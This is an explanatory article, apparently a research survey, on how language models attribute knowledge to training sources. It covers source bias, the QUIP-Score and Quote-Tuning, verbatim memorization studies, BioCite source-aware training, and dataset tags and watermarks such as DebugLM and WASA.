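Outlet names can affect a model's choices even when it doesn't have to recall them. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models select news stories and found that switching the outlets attached to the same stories noticeably changed the selection. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, though smaller models showed only weak preferences. For websites in general, Proma and colleagues' list of outside sources is only weak evidence, and it doesn't show how often a model would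 name a small site.

### How a famous source gets the credit

A model's tendency to favour familiar names can also make it credit the wrong document for something it learned. Suppose that only the sailor's blog gives the date when the invented lighthouse at Marrick Point was first lit, but the training data also contains many citations of a well-known lighthouse guide that never mentions Marrick Point. The model may name the guide as its source for the date.

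Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of the choice. It combines a prior, which is how likely each source is before we consider the claim, with how well the claim fits each source. Suppose that, of every 100 citations of these two sources in the training data, 98 are of the guide and 2 are of the blog. Suppose also that 5% of the guide's citations accompany a claim about when a small lighthouse was first lit, compared with 50% of the blog's. Then

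P(guide | claim) = (0.98 × 0.05) / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.50) = 0.049 / 0.059 ≈ 0.83.

The claim fits the blog ten times better, but the guide was 49 times more likely to begin with, so the guide is still about five times more likely to be the source. A model that always gives the most probable source will name the guide every time. One that picks sources in proportion to their probability will name it about 83% of the time.

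Learning to predict text pushes a language model's probabilities towards frequencies like these, although the model doesn't do this sum explicitly. The prior misleads it only because its memory of the two documents is vague. If it remembered that the guide never mentions Marrick Point, the 5% would become zero for this claim, and the model would favour the blog however famous the guide was.

A reader who opens the guide will discover the mistake, unless a new edition has added the date since the model was trained. In that case the guide supports the answer, as the county leaflet does, but the model did not learn the answer from either.

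## Can a model be made to quote its training data word for word?

A model can quote a source instead of naming it. If a sentence in its answer exactly matches a training document, a reader can find the document by searching for the sentence, even when the model could not have given the title. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have tried to get models to quote more, both by changing the prompt and by further training.

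### Prompting with "According to Wikipedia"

*According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023) added an instruction such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to the end of ordinary questions. The team hoped this would steer a model towards wording it had memorized from Wikipedia, which most language models have probably seen in training. The models had no search, so any Wikipedia text in their answers came from their weights.

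To measure the effect they devised the QUIP-Score (short for Quoted Information Precision), the share of an answer's character sequences that occur in a chosen corpus. For an answer Y and a corpus C,

QUIP(Y; C) = (number of n-character sequences in Y that occur in C) / (number of n-character sequences in Y).

The sequences overlap, and spaces count as characters. Weller and colleagues set n to 25, or about five words, and averaged the score over all answers.

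Suppose n = 5, the corpus contains only "The lamp was lit in 1874." and a model writes "was lit in 1879". The model's text has 15 characters and so contains 11 five-character sequences, starting with "was l" and "as li". All but the last occur in the corpus, so the score is 10/11, or 91%, although the date is wrong. An error in the middle of a long passage breaks more sequences, because more of them include it.

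Paraphrases score almost nothing, and a change in capitalization or spacing breaks a match. But common phrases match even when nothing is being quoted. Whole Wikipedia pages averaged 99.9%, while documents drawn at random from the Pile, a large public training corpus, averaged 17%, so scores for model answers should be compared with 17% rather than zero.

### The index behind the score

The score requires a fast way to check whether a sequence occurs in Wikipedia. Weller and colleagues used a Bloom filter, which *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) had proposed for recording what a training corpus contains.

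A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions each convert a sequence into a position in the row. If the positions for "was l" are 3, 8 and 12, adding that sequence sets those three bits to 1. To look the sequence up later, the software computes the same positions and checks their bits. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence was never added. If all three are 1, it almost certainly was, though a false match is possible because other sequences may have set the same bits.

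The filter is small because it stores no text. Marone and Van Durme's filter for the Pile is 27 GB, about 3% of the corpus's size, and gives a false match for roughly one in a thousand sequences that aren't in the corpus. But it can't show where in the corpus a match occurs. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a model for writing computer code, therefore pairs a Bloom filter for quick checks with a full search index that users can consult to find the source.

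### What the prompts achieved

The table shows ChatGPT's results on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

| Instruction added to the question | QUIP-Score (Wikipedia) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0% | 33.9% |
| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| "Here's a direct quote" from Wikipedia | 33.8% | 27.6% |
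| Use information from Reddit | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Use no information from Wikipedia | 32.0% | 32.0% |

The best prompt raised the score by 4.2 points, but most of the answer still didn't match Wikipedia. The prompt with a promise of a direct quote raised it by only one point and made the answers less accurate.

Telling ChatGPT not to use Wikipedia made almost no difference. On ELI5, a set of questions from Reddit that need long answers, the score rose slightly, from 24.1% to 24.7%. Asking for information from Reddit had a much larger effect, lowering the score. This is probably because naming a source changes the style of the answer, and an answer in the style of Reddit contains fewer encyclopedic phrases. If so, the results are little evidence of whether a model can identify which facts it learned from Wikipedia.

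Other models also quoted more when given the best prompt. GPT-4, tested only on ELI5, went from 21.0% to 24.7%. FLAN-T5 XXL had the largest relative gain, 105%, on the same questions, but it started at 14.9%, below the level of random Pile text. Small models gained nothing, and neither did a large one without instruction tuning. Models quoted more when the people or things in a question often appeared together in training data, much as they remember often-cited papers best.

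The method worked for other corpora too. Asking ChatGPT to answer according to PubMed, a database of medical papers, raised its overlap with PubMed by 0.8 to 5.5 points on three sets of medical questions. On tax cases, overlap with the US tax code rose from 4.4% to 13.3%, and accuracy from 52% to 55%.

Weller and colleagues also checked 200 answers by hand, 50 from each quarter of the QUIP scale. They found false information in about a fifth of the answers in the two lower quarters and in 6% of those in the top quarter. This doesn't prove that quoting prevents errors, since it is easier both to quote and to answer correctly when a subject is well documented.

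### Training a model to quote

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained models to quote more without any special prompt. Their method, Quote-Tuning, needs no human labels:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions.
2. Software gives every answer a QUIP-Score against Wikipedia.
3. For each question, the software looks for two answers whose scores differ by more than 10 points and whose lengths differ by less than 10%. If several pairs qualify, it keeps the one with the highest average score. If none does, it drops the question.
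4. Further training makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring answer of each pair.

Suppose four answers to one question have these scores and lengths:

| Answer | QUIP-Score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 100 |
| B | 41% | 104 |
| C | 38% | 150 |
| D | 30% | 98 |

A and C differ too much in length. A and B, A and D, and B and D all qualify. Of these pairs, A and B have the highest average, so the model learns to prefer A to B. The length rule stops it from learning to write shorter or longer answers instead of quoting more. When Zhang and colleagues removed the rule, answers became about 10% shorter.

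No step checks whether an answer is correct. The team relied on the model having written both answers in response to the question, which should keep any quoted text relevant.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs of answers. For a question x with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, it minimizes

−log σ( β [ log (P(y₁ | x) / P₀(y₁ | x)) − log (P(y₂ | x) / P₀(y₂ | x)) ] ).

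Here P is the probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, quoted far more after this training than it did with the Wikipedia prompt:

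| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.9% | 26.8% |
| Wikipedia prompt | 36.2% | 28.0% |
| Best-scoring of 32 answers | 50.4% | 37.6% |
| Quote-Tuning | 54.5% | 41.4% |

The model was trained only on Natural Questions, so the ELI5 result shows that quoting carries over to other kinds of question. Three other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters gained between 10 and 15 points on Natural Questions. In a separate test, the base version of Llama 2 continued Wikipedia passages, and its score rose from 25.7% to 59.2%.

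The effect on answer quality is less certain. On Natural Questions, the overlap in wording between the model's answers and the reference answers rose slightly. But those references are Wikipedia passages, so copying Wikipedia's phrasing tends to raise the overlap whether or not the answers improve. On ELI5, where the references come from Reddit, the overlap fell from 18.8% to 18.3%.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, gives better evidence. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, according to two models trained to judge them. Part of the change was greater caution, since the tuned model gave more uninformative answers. Scores on four tests of general ability fell by less than two points.

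A wordier answer can get a higher QUIP-Score. Asked for the maximum data rate of the 802.11a wireless standard, the original model correctly answered 54 megabits per second in one short sentence and scored 7.1%. The tuned model gave the same figure in two long sentences padded with background and scored 32.3%. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the score doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones, although long ones are more useful to a reader who wants to find the source.

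### How much can newer models quote?

Research on copyright suggests that models memorize much more exact text than they normally produce. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 81 copyrighted books in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* and got no matching passage longer than 26 words. After further training, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85% to 90% of some books that were not used in that training, including single passages of more than 460 words. These percentages combine 100 attempts per excerpt and count any match of five words or more. When the further training used a different author's books, about three-quarters of the matching text was in runs of fewer than ten words.

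Ordinary post-training seems to hide the text a model has memorized. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) gave models the openings of book passages and counted how often the models continued the passages nearly word for word. The rate was 16% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 1.8% after instruction tuning.

The team then used DPO to train models to prefer a paraphrase to a passage they had memorized, the opposite of Quote-Tuning. This reduced copying, but it also cut the base model's success rate at reciting famous books and poems on request from 26.5% to 1.5%. A version that let the prompt allow or forbid copying worked better. When copying was allowed, an instruction-tuned model recited about as well as before, at 27.5%. When it was forbidden, the model continued 7.6% of web passages nearly word for word, down from 19.9%. Before this training, an instruction not to copy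 had reduced the figure only to 16.0%, which fits ChatGPT's weak response to being told to avoid Wikipedia.

Even with permission, this model failed to recite almost three-quarters of the works, though a recitation counted if it matched about half of the original's first 50 words. Larger models should do better. The link between size and recall is strong enough that *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses recall of 37 well-known texts to estimate a model's size.

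### What does an exact match prove?

Text that a model quotes from its training corpus may appear there many times. Marone and Van Durme found that 7.5% of 25-character sequences in a large part of the Pile also occurred elsewhere in it, compared with 1.6% of 50-character sequences. The share is probably higher for text that models quote, because they memorize repeated text best. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that much of what OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, had memorized was software licences and other boilerplate. A search tool such as OLMoTrace can list the training documents that contain a phrase, but it cannot show which copy the model learned the phrase from.

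A model that completes a passage word for word may not have needed an exact copy of it in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that each model could finish exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models, which still finished up to 40% of the passages word for word.

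The researchers searched the data for a sample of these passages and found near-duplicates of every one. When they deleted any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the model could still reproduce about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Finding a quoted sentence in one document therefore doesn't show that the model needed that document to write it.

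Failing to find a passage in a corpus is also weak evidence that the model never trained on it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* searched two huge web corpora for the longest passages that its models had reproduced. Exact matching failed to find about 90% of those over 150 words, but only 13% were missing when the search ignored capitals and punctuation. The search also has to cover the corpus the model was trained on, and the leading developers don't publish theirs. Because those corpora are unpublished, verbatim recall is also used to test whether a text was in training, as in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026).

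Overlap with the training data also doesn't make an answer correct. Weller and colleagues asked a small model to complete the slogan of Smokey Bear, the mascot of an American campaign against forest fires. It replied "Only you can remember", which is wrong and has nothing to do with fires, yet the Wikipedia prompt increased its explanation's overlap with Wikipedia. Long quotations can also come from the wrong passage. In the copyright experiments, 40% of the passages over 20 words that GPT-4o reproduced came from a different part of the book than the one requested.

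When a model gives both a quotation and a reference, the two may not match. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) records a chatbot that quoted the Qur'an's line "There is no compulsion in religion" and cited verse 2:62. The line is from verse 2:256, so a reader would find the source by searching for the words but not by looking up the cited verse.

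## How does source-aware training tie a document's identifier to its content?

In source-aware training, developers insert each document's identifier into its text, continue pretraining a model on these documents, and then teach the model to give the identifier after an answer. Khalifa and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 and tested it on invented biographies. In one version, a small model named the right document out of 100,000 for nearly half of the questions it answered correctly.

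### Forerunners

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained Galactica, Meta's science model, to cite by replacing each citation in its training papers with the cited paper's title and first author's surname, set between two special markers. To get a reference, a user starts a sentence, adds the opening marker and lets the model continue. Asked for the papers that introduced 644 machine-learning methods and datasets, the largest version was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 30.9% for the best search system in the test. It also restored 36.6% of the citations removed from real papers. The model was biased towards popular papers, but less so at larger sizes. Because Galactica learned these links from papers that cite a work, the method can't teach a model to cite a web page that no paper cites.

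In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) at Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, to give an answer followed by the address of a Wikipedia page. A keyword search then picked the best paragraph from that page. PaLM's answer matched the reference answer on 50.1% of questions. Human raters judged that the paragraph supported the answer in 46.0% of cases, compared with 65.5% for a far smaller system that searched before answering.

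In generative retrieval, the model produces only the identifier. In *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index*, Tay, Tran and colleagues (2022) trained models on documents paired with their identifiers and on questions paired with the identifier of the article that answers them. In one test, a model that learned to produce the identifier from the document had the right top choice for 13.5% of questions, compared with 0% for a model that learned to produce the document from the identifier.

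### The training objective

Source-aware training has two stages. Let xᵢ be the text of document i, cᵢ its identifier, and x̂ᵢ the text with the identifier inserted. Continual pretraining adjusts the model to maximize

Σᵢ log P(x̂ᵢ).

Source-aware training applies the ordinary pretraining objective to altered text, so developers can use it on an existing model with almost no change to their software.

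Instruction tuning then uses examples that consist of a question zᵢ, a correct answer rᵢ and the identifier cᵢ of a document that supports it. The objective is

Σᵢ [ log P(rᵢ | zᵢ) + log P(cᵢ | rᵢ, zᵢ) ].

The term log P(rᵢ | zᵢ) rewards the correct answer, and log P(cᵢ | rᵢ, zᵢ) rewards the correct identifier given that answer. The model has to learn the link between fact and identifier before this stage, during continual pretraining.

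### One document, four placements

Khalifa and colleagues built BioCite, a corpus of 100,000 short documents about invented people. Real text would have made the results hard to interpret, because a fact may appear in many documents and the model may already know it. In BioCite, each fact appears in exactly one document, so the researchers know where the model learned it. Each person has up to six facts: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. To make a document, software picks two to four people at random and states some of their facts using sentence templates. The average document has about four facts and 57 tokens.

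The identifier joins the first three letters of each person's surname, in random order. Here is one BioCite document, shortened from eight facts to four, under each of the placements that Khalifa and colleagues compared:

| Placement | Text the model trains on |
|---|---|
| None | Marleigh Austin works at SpaceX. Kyle Goodwin studied at Washington State University. Isaiah Brown studied Graphic Design. Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. |
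| Start | `bro-goo-aus-joh` Marleigh Austin works at SpaceX. Kyle Goodwin studied at Washington State University. Isaiah Brown studied Graphic Design. Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. |
| End | Marleigh Austin works at SpaceX. Kyle Goodwin studied at Washington State University. Isaiah Brown studied Graphic Design. Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. `bro-goo-aus-joh` |
| After every sentence | Marleigh Austin works at SpaceX. `bro-goo-aus-joh` Kyle Goodwin studied at Washington State University. `bro-goo-aus-joh` Isaiah Brown studied Graphic Design. `bro-goo-aus-joh` Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. `bro-goo-aus-joh` |

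The real text also has a special marker on each side of the identifier, an idea borrowed from Galactica.

The placement determines what the model learns to predict from what. For a document with text x and identifier c, the objective breaks down as follows:

- Identifier at the start: log P(c) + log P(x | c)
- Identifier at the end: log P(x) + log P(c | x)
- Identifier after every sentence s₁, s₂ and so on: log P(s₁) + log P(c | s₁) + log P(s₂ | s₁, c) + log P(c | s₁, c, s₂) + …

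When the identifier comes at the start of the document, no term in the training objective rewards the model for predicting the identifier from the text. When it comes at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document. Only when the identifier is repeated does the objective include a term, log P(c | s₁), for predicting the identifier c from a single fact s₁.

### Keeping packed documents apart

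Training software usually packs many short documents into one long sequence to keep processors busy. A model makes each prediction using attention, a mechanism that draws on the earlier tokens in the sequence. A sequence of 2,000 tokens can hold about 30 BioCite documents, so the model could draw on the text of all the others when predicting the last document's identifier.

In early experiments, the model linked identifiers to facts from unrelated documents earlier in the sequence, which severely damaged its ability to cite. Khalifa and colleagues fixed this by letting an identifier's tokens attend only to tokens from their own document.

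### Training on half the documents, testing on the rest

Continual pretraining uses all 100,000 documents, each with its identifier, but instruction tuning uses questions about only half of them. The main test uses 20,000 questions about the other half.

The training questions cover only half of the documents, so success on the other half shows that the model learned a general skill, which it can apply to any document from continual pretraining. If the questions had covered every document, the model could have memorized which identifier goes with which question. The split is also realistic, since few developers would have the resources to write example questions for every document in a large corpus.

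The model was TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. Training made ten passes over the documents and three over the instruction examples. Each document came in three versions with its sentences in different orders, so each fact appeared 30 times during continual pretraining.

### Reciting the document before citing it

Khalifa and colleagues also tried to make a single identifier at the end of each document work by training the model to answer the question, recite the rest of the document from memory and then give the identifier. They call this chain-of-thought attribution, after the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps.

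Suppose the question is where Kyle Goodwin studied. The model answers "Washington State University", continues with the document's sentences about Isaiah Brown and Lora Johnston, and ends with the identifier `bro-goo-aus-joh`. It has then recreated much of the text that preceded the identifier in training, whereas the question and answer alone contain only one of the document's facts.

Reciting makes both the training examples and the answers longer. The added length is small in BioCite, where only a few sentences can follow a fact. With a real article, the model might have to recite thousands of words correctly before it reached the identifier.

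### How well did it work?

The model could cite documents from the half without example questions only when the identifier followed every sentence, or when the identifier came at the end and the model recited the document before giving it. A single identifier at the start or the end worked poorly without recitation.

The table gives the results for repeated identifiers and the answer accuracy of a model trained without any. The last column is answer accuracy multiplied by Hits@1, which is measured only on correctly answered questions.

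| Identifier | Correct answers | Hits@1 | Right answer and right source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | – | – |
| Parts of surnames | 88.8% | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Random numbers | 95.9% | 39.8% | 38.2% |

Picking one of 100,000 identifiers at random would almost never give the right one. A stricter comparison is a model that has learned which documents mention a person but not which facts each document contains. Each person has at most six facts, and no fact appears twice, so no person can appear in more than six documents. Choosing at random among a person's documents would therefore be right at least one time in six. The results are well above that minimum, so the model had probably learned something about individual facts.

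Training with identifiers also made the answers more accurate, whether the identifiers appeared after every sentence or the model recited the document first. Khalifa and colleagues conjecture that the identifiers ground the model more firmly in its training documents. The model answers before it cites, so the citation can't have helped it find the answer. Hints in the surnames can't explain the gain either, because identifiers made of random numbers produced the most accurate answers.

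Putting the identifier at the start of the document made answers much less accurate. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model came to depend on an identifier before any fact, so it did worse on questions without one. This problem may be avoidable. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues left out the label 10% of the time during training and put an empty label before each test question. Their model averaged 47.7% on nine general tests when trained with web addresses at the start, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training.

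BioCite is an easy setting in some respects. Every fact has one fixed wording, and each type of fact has one matching question, so the model never has to recognize a paraphrase. Exactly one document is correct to cite. Huang and colleagues found that repeating identifiers brought little improvement on real text.

### Why one identifier at the end fails

Placing the identifier at the end of a document fails because the model has different information in training and testing. During continual pretraining, it predicts the identifier after reading the whole document. At test time, it has only a question and a short answer, which together express one fact. Learning to predict `bro-goo-aus-joh` from a document's four facts together doesn't ensure that the model can predict it from any one of them.

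Huang and colleagues measured this gap directly in a model with 7 billion parameters. They placed titles after invented documents, trained the model, and then checked how often it ranked the correct title first when given different amounts of information:

| What the model is given | Standard training | More passes over the same text |
|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% |
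| A question and its correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% |

Further passes made the model much better at recognizing whole documents but slightly worse at citing a source for an answer. A developer who tested only with full documents would wrongly conclude that the extra training had improved citation.

Tay and colleagues also trained their models to produce an identifier from a document, yet those models could find articles from short questions. One likely reason is that they used only the first 32 tokens of each Wikipedia article, which usually name the article's subject, as the question often does. Results got noticeably worse when the input was longer than 64 tokens. A BioCite document, by contrast, mixes facts about several people, so it has no single subject for a question to match. Tay and colleagues also trained their models on documents and question-identifier pairs together, which worked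 better than training on the documents first and the questions afterwards.

### Why shuffling sentences helps

Repeating the identifier didn't teach the model to cite unless it also saw each document with its sentences in several different orders. Khalifa and colleagues compared this with copying each fact into several other documents, which improved the model's answers but left Hits@1 unchanged.

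Copying a fact into more documents gives the model more chances to learn it, but doesn't strengthen the fact's link to any one identifier. If the fact about Lora Johnston's employer appears in three documents, for example, the model sees it with three different identifiers. Shuffling keeps the fact with the same identifier while changing the sentences around it.

The order of sentences may matter for another reason. After the first sentence, the model must recall the identifier from a single fact, but after every later sentence it can copy the identifier from earlier in the document. If the order never changes, the model has to recall the identifier only for the fact in the first sentence.

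Shuffling lets other facts come first. In a document with n facts and three random orders, the chance that a particular fact comes first at least once is

1 − ((n − 1) / n)³.

This is 58% for four facts and 33% for eight. If this explanation is right, the model learns little from most of the repeated identifiers except how to copy.

Copying would also help explain why fact-rich documents were harder for the model to cite, since each fact in a long document is less likely to come first. Khalifa and colleagues instead suggest that an identifier has limited capacity and must be linked to more facts when the document is longer. Both could be true. Documents with many facts also tend to mention more people, which makes their identifiers longer and gives the model more chances to get one wrong. But fact-rich documents were also harder to cite when the model recited before citing, and copying can't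 explain that result because the identifier appears only once. The model may go wrong there because it has more text to recite.

### What it costs the model

Repeating the identifier after every sentence adds about 80% more tokens to the training text. Shuffling also triples the text, from 5.7 million tokens to 17.1 million, not counting identifiers. Training on the extra text takes little compute for BioCite but would be very expensive for a corpus of trillions of tokens. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources that are worth citing, such as Wikipedia.

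The training can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Khalifa and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. It rose even when they trained without identifiers, because BioCite's repetitive sentences are unlike normal prose. Repeating the identifier raised it most, and placing a single identifier at the start also raised it a great deal. Placing the identifier at the end and having the model recite before citing raised it less than repetition did. Khalifa and colleagues consider this the best compromise between citing well and preserving the model's general ability.

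Identifiers that read like ordinary language may do less harm. Huang and colleagues trained a model on a narrow set of invented documents and found that its perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 6.7 to 32.2 even without identifiers. It reached 60.2 with a number at the end of each document, 54.3 with a title at the end, and 39.8 with repeated titles, so repetition was not the main problem in their test.

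Perplexity was also a poor measure of lost knowledge. After further training on trivia questions, all of these models answered between 49% and 51% of questions correctly, compared with 56.0% for the model that had not been trained on the narrow documents.

Mixing labels into ordinary pretraining may avoid most of the damage. When Fan and colleagues placed web addresses after the text throughout a model's pretraining, the model averaged 46.8% on general tests, almost the same as with ordinary training.

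### Choosing an identifier

In BioCite, the identifiers that were easier to learn were also easier to guess. Identifiers made from parts of surnames gave a higher Hits@1 than random numbers, but they also reveal something about the document. Khalifa and colleagues tried to limit guessing by building BioCite from only 557 surnames. With about three people per document, each surname appears in roughly 540 documents, so a surname narrows the choice without identifying the document. The overlap between the model's predictions for people with the same surname also suggested that it wasn't relying on surnames alone.

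Titles are even easier to learn. Huang and colleagues gave a model with about 1 billion parameters the text of scientific papers and asked it to rank their identifiers. After training with titles as identifiers, the model ranked the correct one first 53.3% of the time, compared with 26.7% to 32.0% for identifiers made of keywords. Before any training on the papers, it ranked the correct title first 9.7% of the time, which shows that titles themselves reveal some of a paper's content.

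Numeric identifiers did worst in the same test, at 2.0%, even though their digits grouped papers by topic. Such digits had helped in Tay and colleagues' work, where the biggest model's Hits@1 on the largest set of documents was 40.4% with topic-based digits and 23.8% with arbitrary ones. The two studies' results may differ because of the type of training. Tay and colleagues trained their models to produce an identifier as a separate task, whereas Huang and colleagues put it directly after the text, where a title is a more natural continuation than a string of digits.

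While building Galactica, Taylor and colleagues found that titles gave more accurate citations than codes made of letters and numbers, but that small models were more likely to invent titles. Constrained decoding removes that risk if every document has a distinct title. Many web pages have no usable title, so developers who want a model to cite them must first write one.

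## Can a model name the dataset rather than the document?

A model can also name the dataset or data provider behind an answer rather than the specific document. It does this with a provenance tag, a token or short code that stands for a whole collection of text. Models learn these tags well when the collections are few and distinct, but they make more mistakes as the number of collections grows. A tag is little help to a reader who wants to check a fact, because they would have to search the whole collection for it. The main users of tags are developers and data providers.

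### Why tag a whole dataset?

A model has far fewer labels to learn if each one covers a dataset rather than a document. In BioCite, the model had to choose among 100,000 identifiers, each attached to about four facts. A developer with five datasets needs only five labels, and each label appears in training with every example from its dataset.

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DEBUGLM* that tags also fit the way developers work. When a model writes insecure code or dangerous instructions, developers usually audit, reweight or remove an entire data source. Mo and colleagues add that complex behaviour tends to come from patterns across a dataset, so it often survives the removal of a few flagged examples. That argument is weaker for single facts. If only one document gives a date, a developer needs to find that document to correct the date.

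### How DebugLM works

DebugLM, the method that Mo and colleagues propose, trains a model to report a dataset only on request:

1. Developers add one new token to the model's vocabulary for each dataset, plus a trigger token that switches tracing on.
2. Software makes two versions of every training example. The ordinary version has a question and its answer. The tracing version also has the trigger before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer.
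3. The model trains on both versions.
4. To trace a behaviour later, a developer puts the trigger before a question, and the model ends its answer with a tag. Without the trigger, it gives only the answer.

For a question q with answer a, trigger t and dataset tag d, training minimizes

−log P(a | q) + β [ −log P(a | t, q) − log P(d | t, q, a) ].

The part before β preserves ordinary answering. The part in brackets, weighted by the constant β, covers the tracing version, and its last term trains the model to predict the tag from the question and answer.

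Mo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B, two open models with 8 billion parameters. They first instruction-tuned the models on a mixture of four datasets, then trained them on a fifth with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The table shows how often each model gave the right tag for questions it had not seen in training.

| Dataset | Contents | Stage | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
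|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Questions about invented authors | 1 | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| ChatDoctor | Medical questions | 1 | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| BeaverTails | Unsafe requests and responses | 1 | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite misconceptions | 1 | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| WMDP | Multiple-choice questions on weapons and hacking | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | | 95.9% | 95.7% |

These averages are high, but random guessing among five tags would be right 20% of the time, and the datasets differ so much in subject and format that a small text classifier does as well. In another test, a language model wrote new questions about TOFU's invented authors, and some questions combined facts from separate training examples. Both models gave the right tag every time, but the right tag was always TOFU.

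DebugLM has been shown to work only in fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining, and its tags cover only the fine-tuning datasets. Qwen-3-8B answered 77.1% of the WMDP questions correctly before fine-tuning and 78.2% afterwards, so it must have learned most of that material in pretraining, yet the fine-tuned model tagged every answer as WMDP. The tag therefore identified the dataset that the question resembled, which need not be where the model learned the answer. There is no tag for pretraining, and every tracing example ends with a tag, so a model asked about something outside the five fine-tuning datasets would probably still name one of them.

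Training with tags raised the models' average scores on the five tasks, probably because DebugLM gives the model several versions of each example to learn from. Llama-3-8B averaged 73.0% correct, compared with 60.8% after the same training without tags, and Qwen-3-8B gained even more. The one exception was WMDP, where Llama-3-8B scored 68.3% with tags and 74.9% without. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3-8B fell from 58.6% before the training to 52.1% after it, and Qwen-3-8B from 70.1% to 68.7%. Mo and colleagues compare these MMLU scores only with the original models, so the drop may come from fine-tuning in general.

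Developers can also block a dataset by putting its tag after the trigger, which makes the model refuse questions related to that dataset and answer the rest. To teach this, the researchers paired training questions with randomly chosen tags and made a refusal the correct response whenever the tag matched the question's dataset. The models then refused nearly all questions from the blocked dataset and almost none from the others. This lets a developer suppress a problem without retraining, even if the tag doesn't show where the knowledge came from.

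### Invisible marks for data providers

*WASA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tags for a different purpose, to credit the people or companies whose text a model draws on. The model inserts a provider's mark into the text it writes. Each mark is a string of ten Unicode characters that are invisible on most screens. Each character is one of six, so there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible marks.

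Before training, software scores each of a provider's sentences by how many of its words are common in that provider's text but rare elsewhere. It inserts the provider's mark at a random point in the top 20% of sentences. An already pretrained model then trains on the marked text (continual pretraining).

For a sentence with words u₁ to u_T and a mark w₁ to w₁₀ after the word u_t, the training objective includes the usual terms for the words plus

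Σⱼ log P(wⱼ | u₁, …, u_t, w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁).

The mark follows at least part of the sentence, so the model learns to predict the provider from the text, as citation requires. A special token precedes each mark, and for the next ten steps the model chooses only among the six invisible characters. *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that GPT-2 Large named the right provider 74.8% of the time with this separation between text and marks, and 45.7% without it.

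To test the method, the researchers gave a model the opening of a sentence from one provider, let it continue, and checked whether the mark it produced belonged to that provider. In the main tests, each provider was a field of research or a single book. Llama 2 7B was right 77.4% of the time with ten research fields and 83.3% with ten books. The next table gives results for more providers. The last row, from the earlier version of the paper, uses Reddit forums as providers, and the last column gives the accuracy of a keyword search through the training text.

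| Providers | Right mark first | Right mark in top five | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 research fields | 77.4% | 99.4% | 60.1% |
| 25 research fields | 72.4% | 96.6% | 46.1% |
| 50 research fields | 63.2% | 90.5% | 26.9% |
| 100 research fields | 49.9% | 82.3% | 19.9% |
| 500 Reddit forums | 35.7% | 54.4% | 19.0% |

The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the model had already seen the prompt sentences with their marks during training. Lu and colleagues also define a text's source as the provider whose data it correlates with most, so a correct mark shows resemblance, as a correct DebugLM tag does.

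The model rarely invented a provider. Of 500 marks that Wang and colleagues examined, about 126 were wrong, and all of them belonged to another real provider. The errors mostly came from text that resembled the work of several providers.

A more worrying error occurs when the true source has no mark. Wang and colleagues trained a model on text from five marked providers and five unmarked ones. The model added a mark to 12% of the sentences it wrote from the unmarked providers' material, each time crediting the wrong provider. Most of a real model's pretraining data would be unmarked, so even a low error rate could produce many false credits.

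### Why a web address before the text doesn't teach citation

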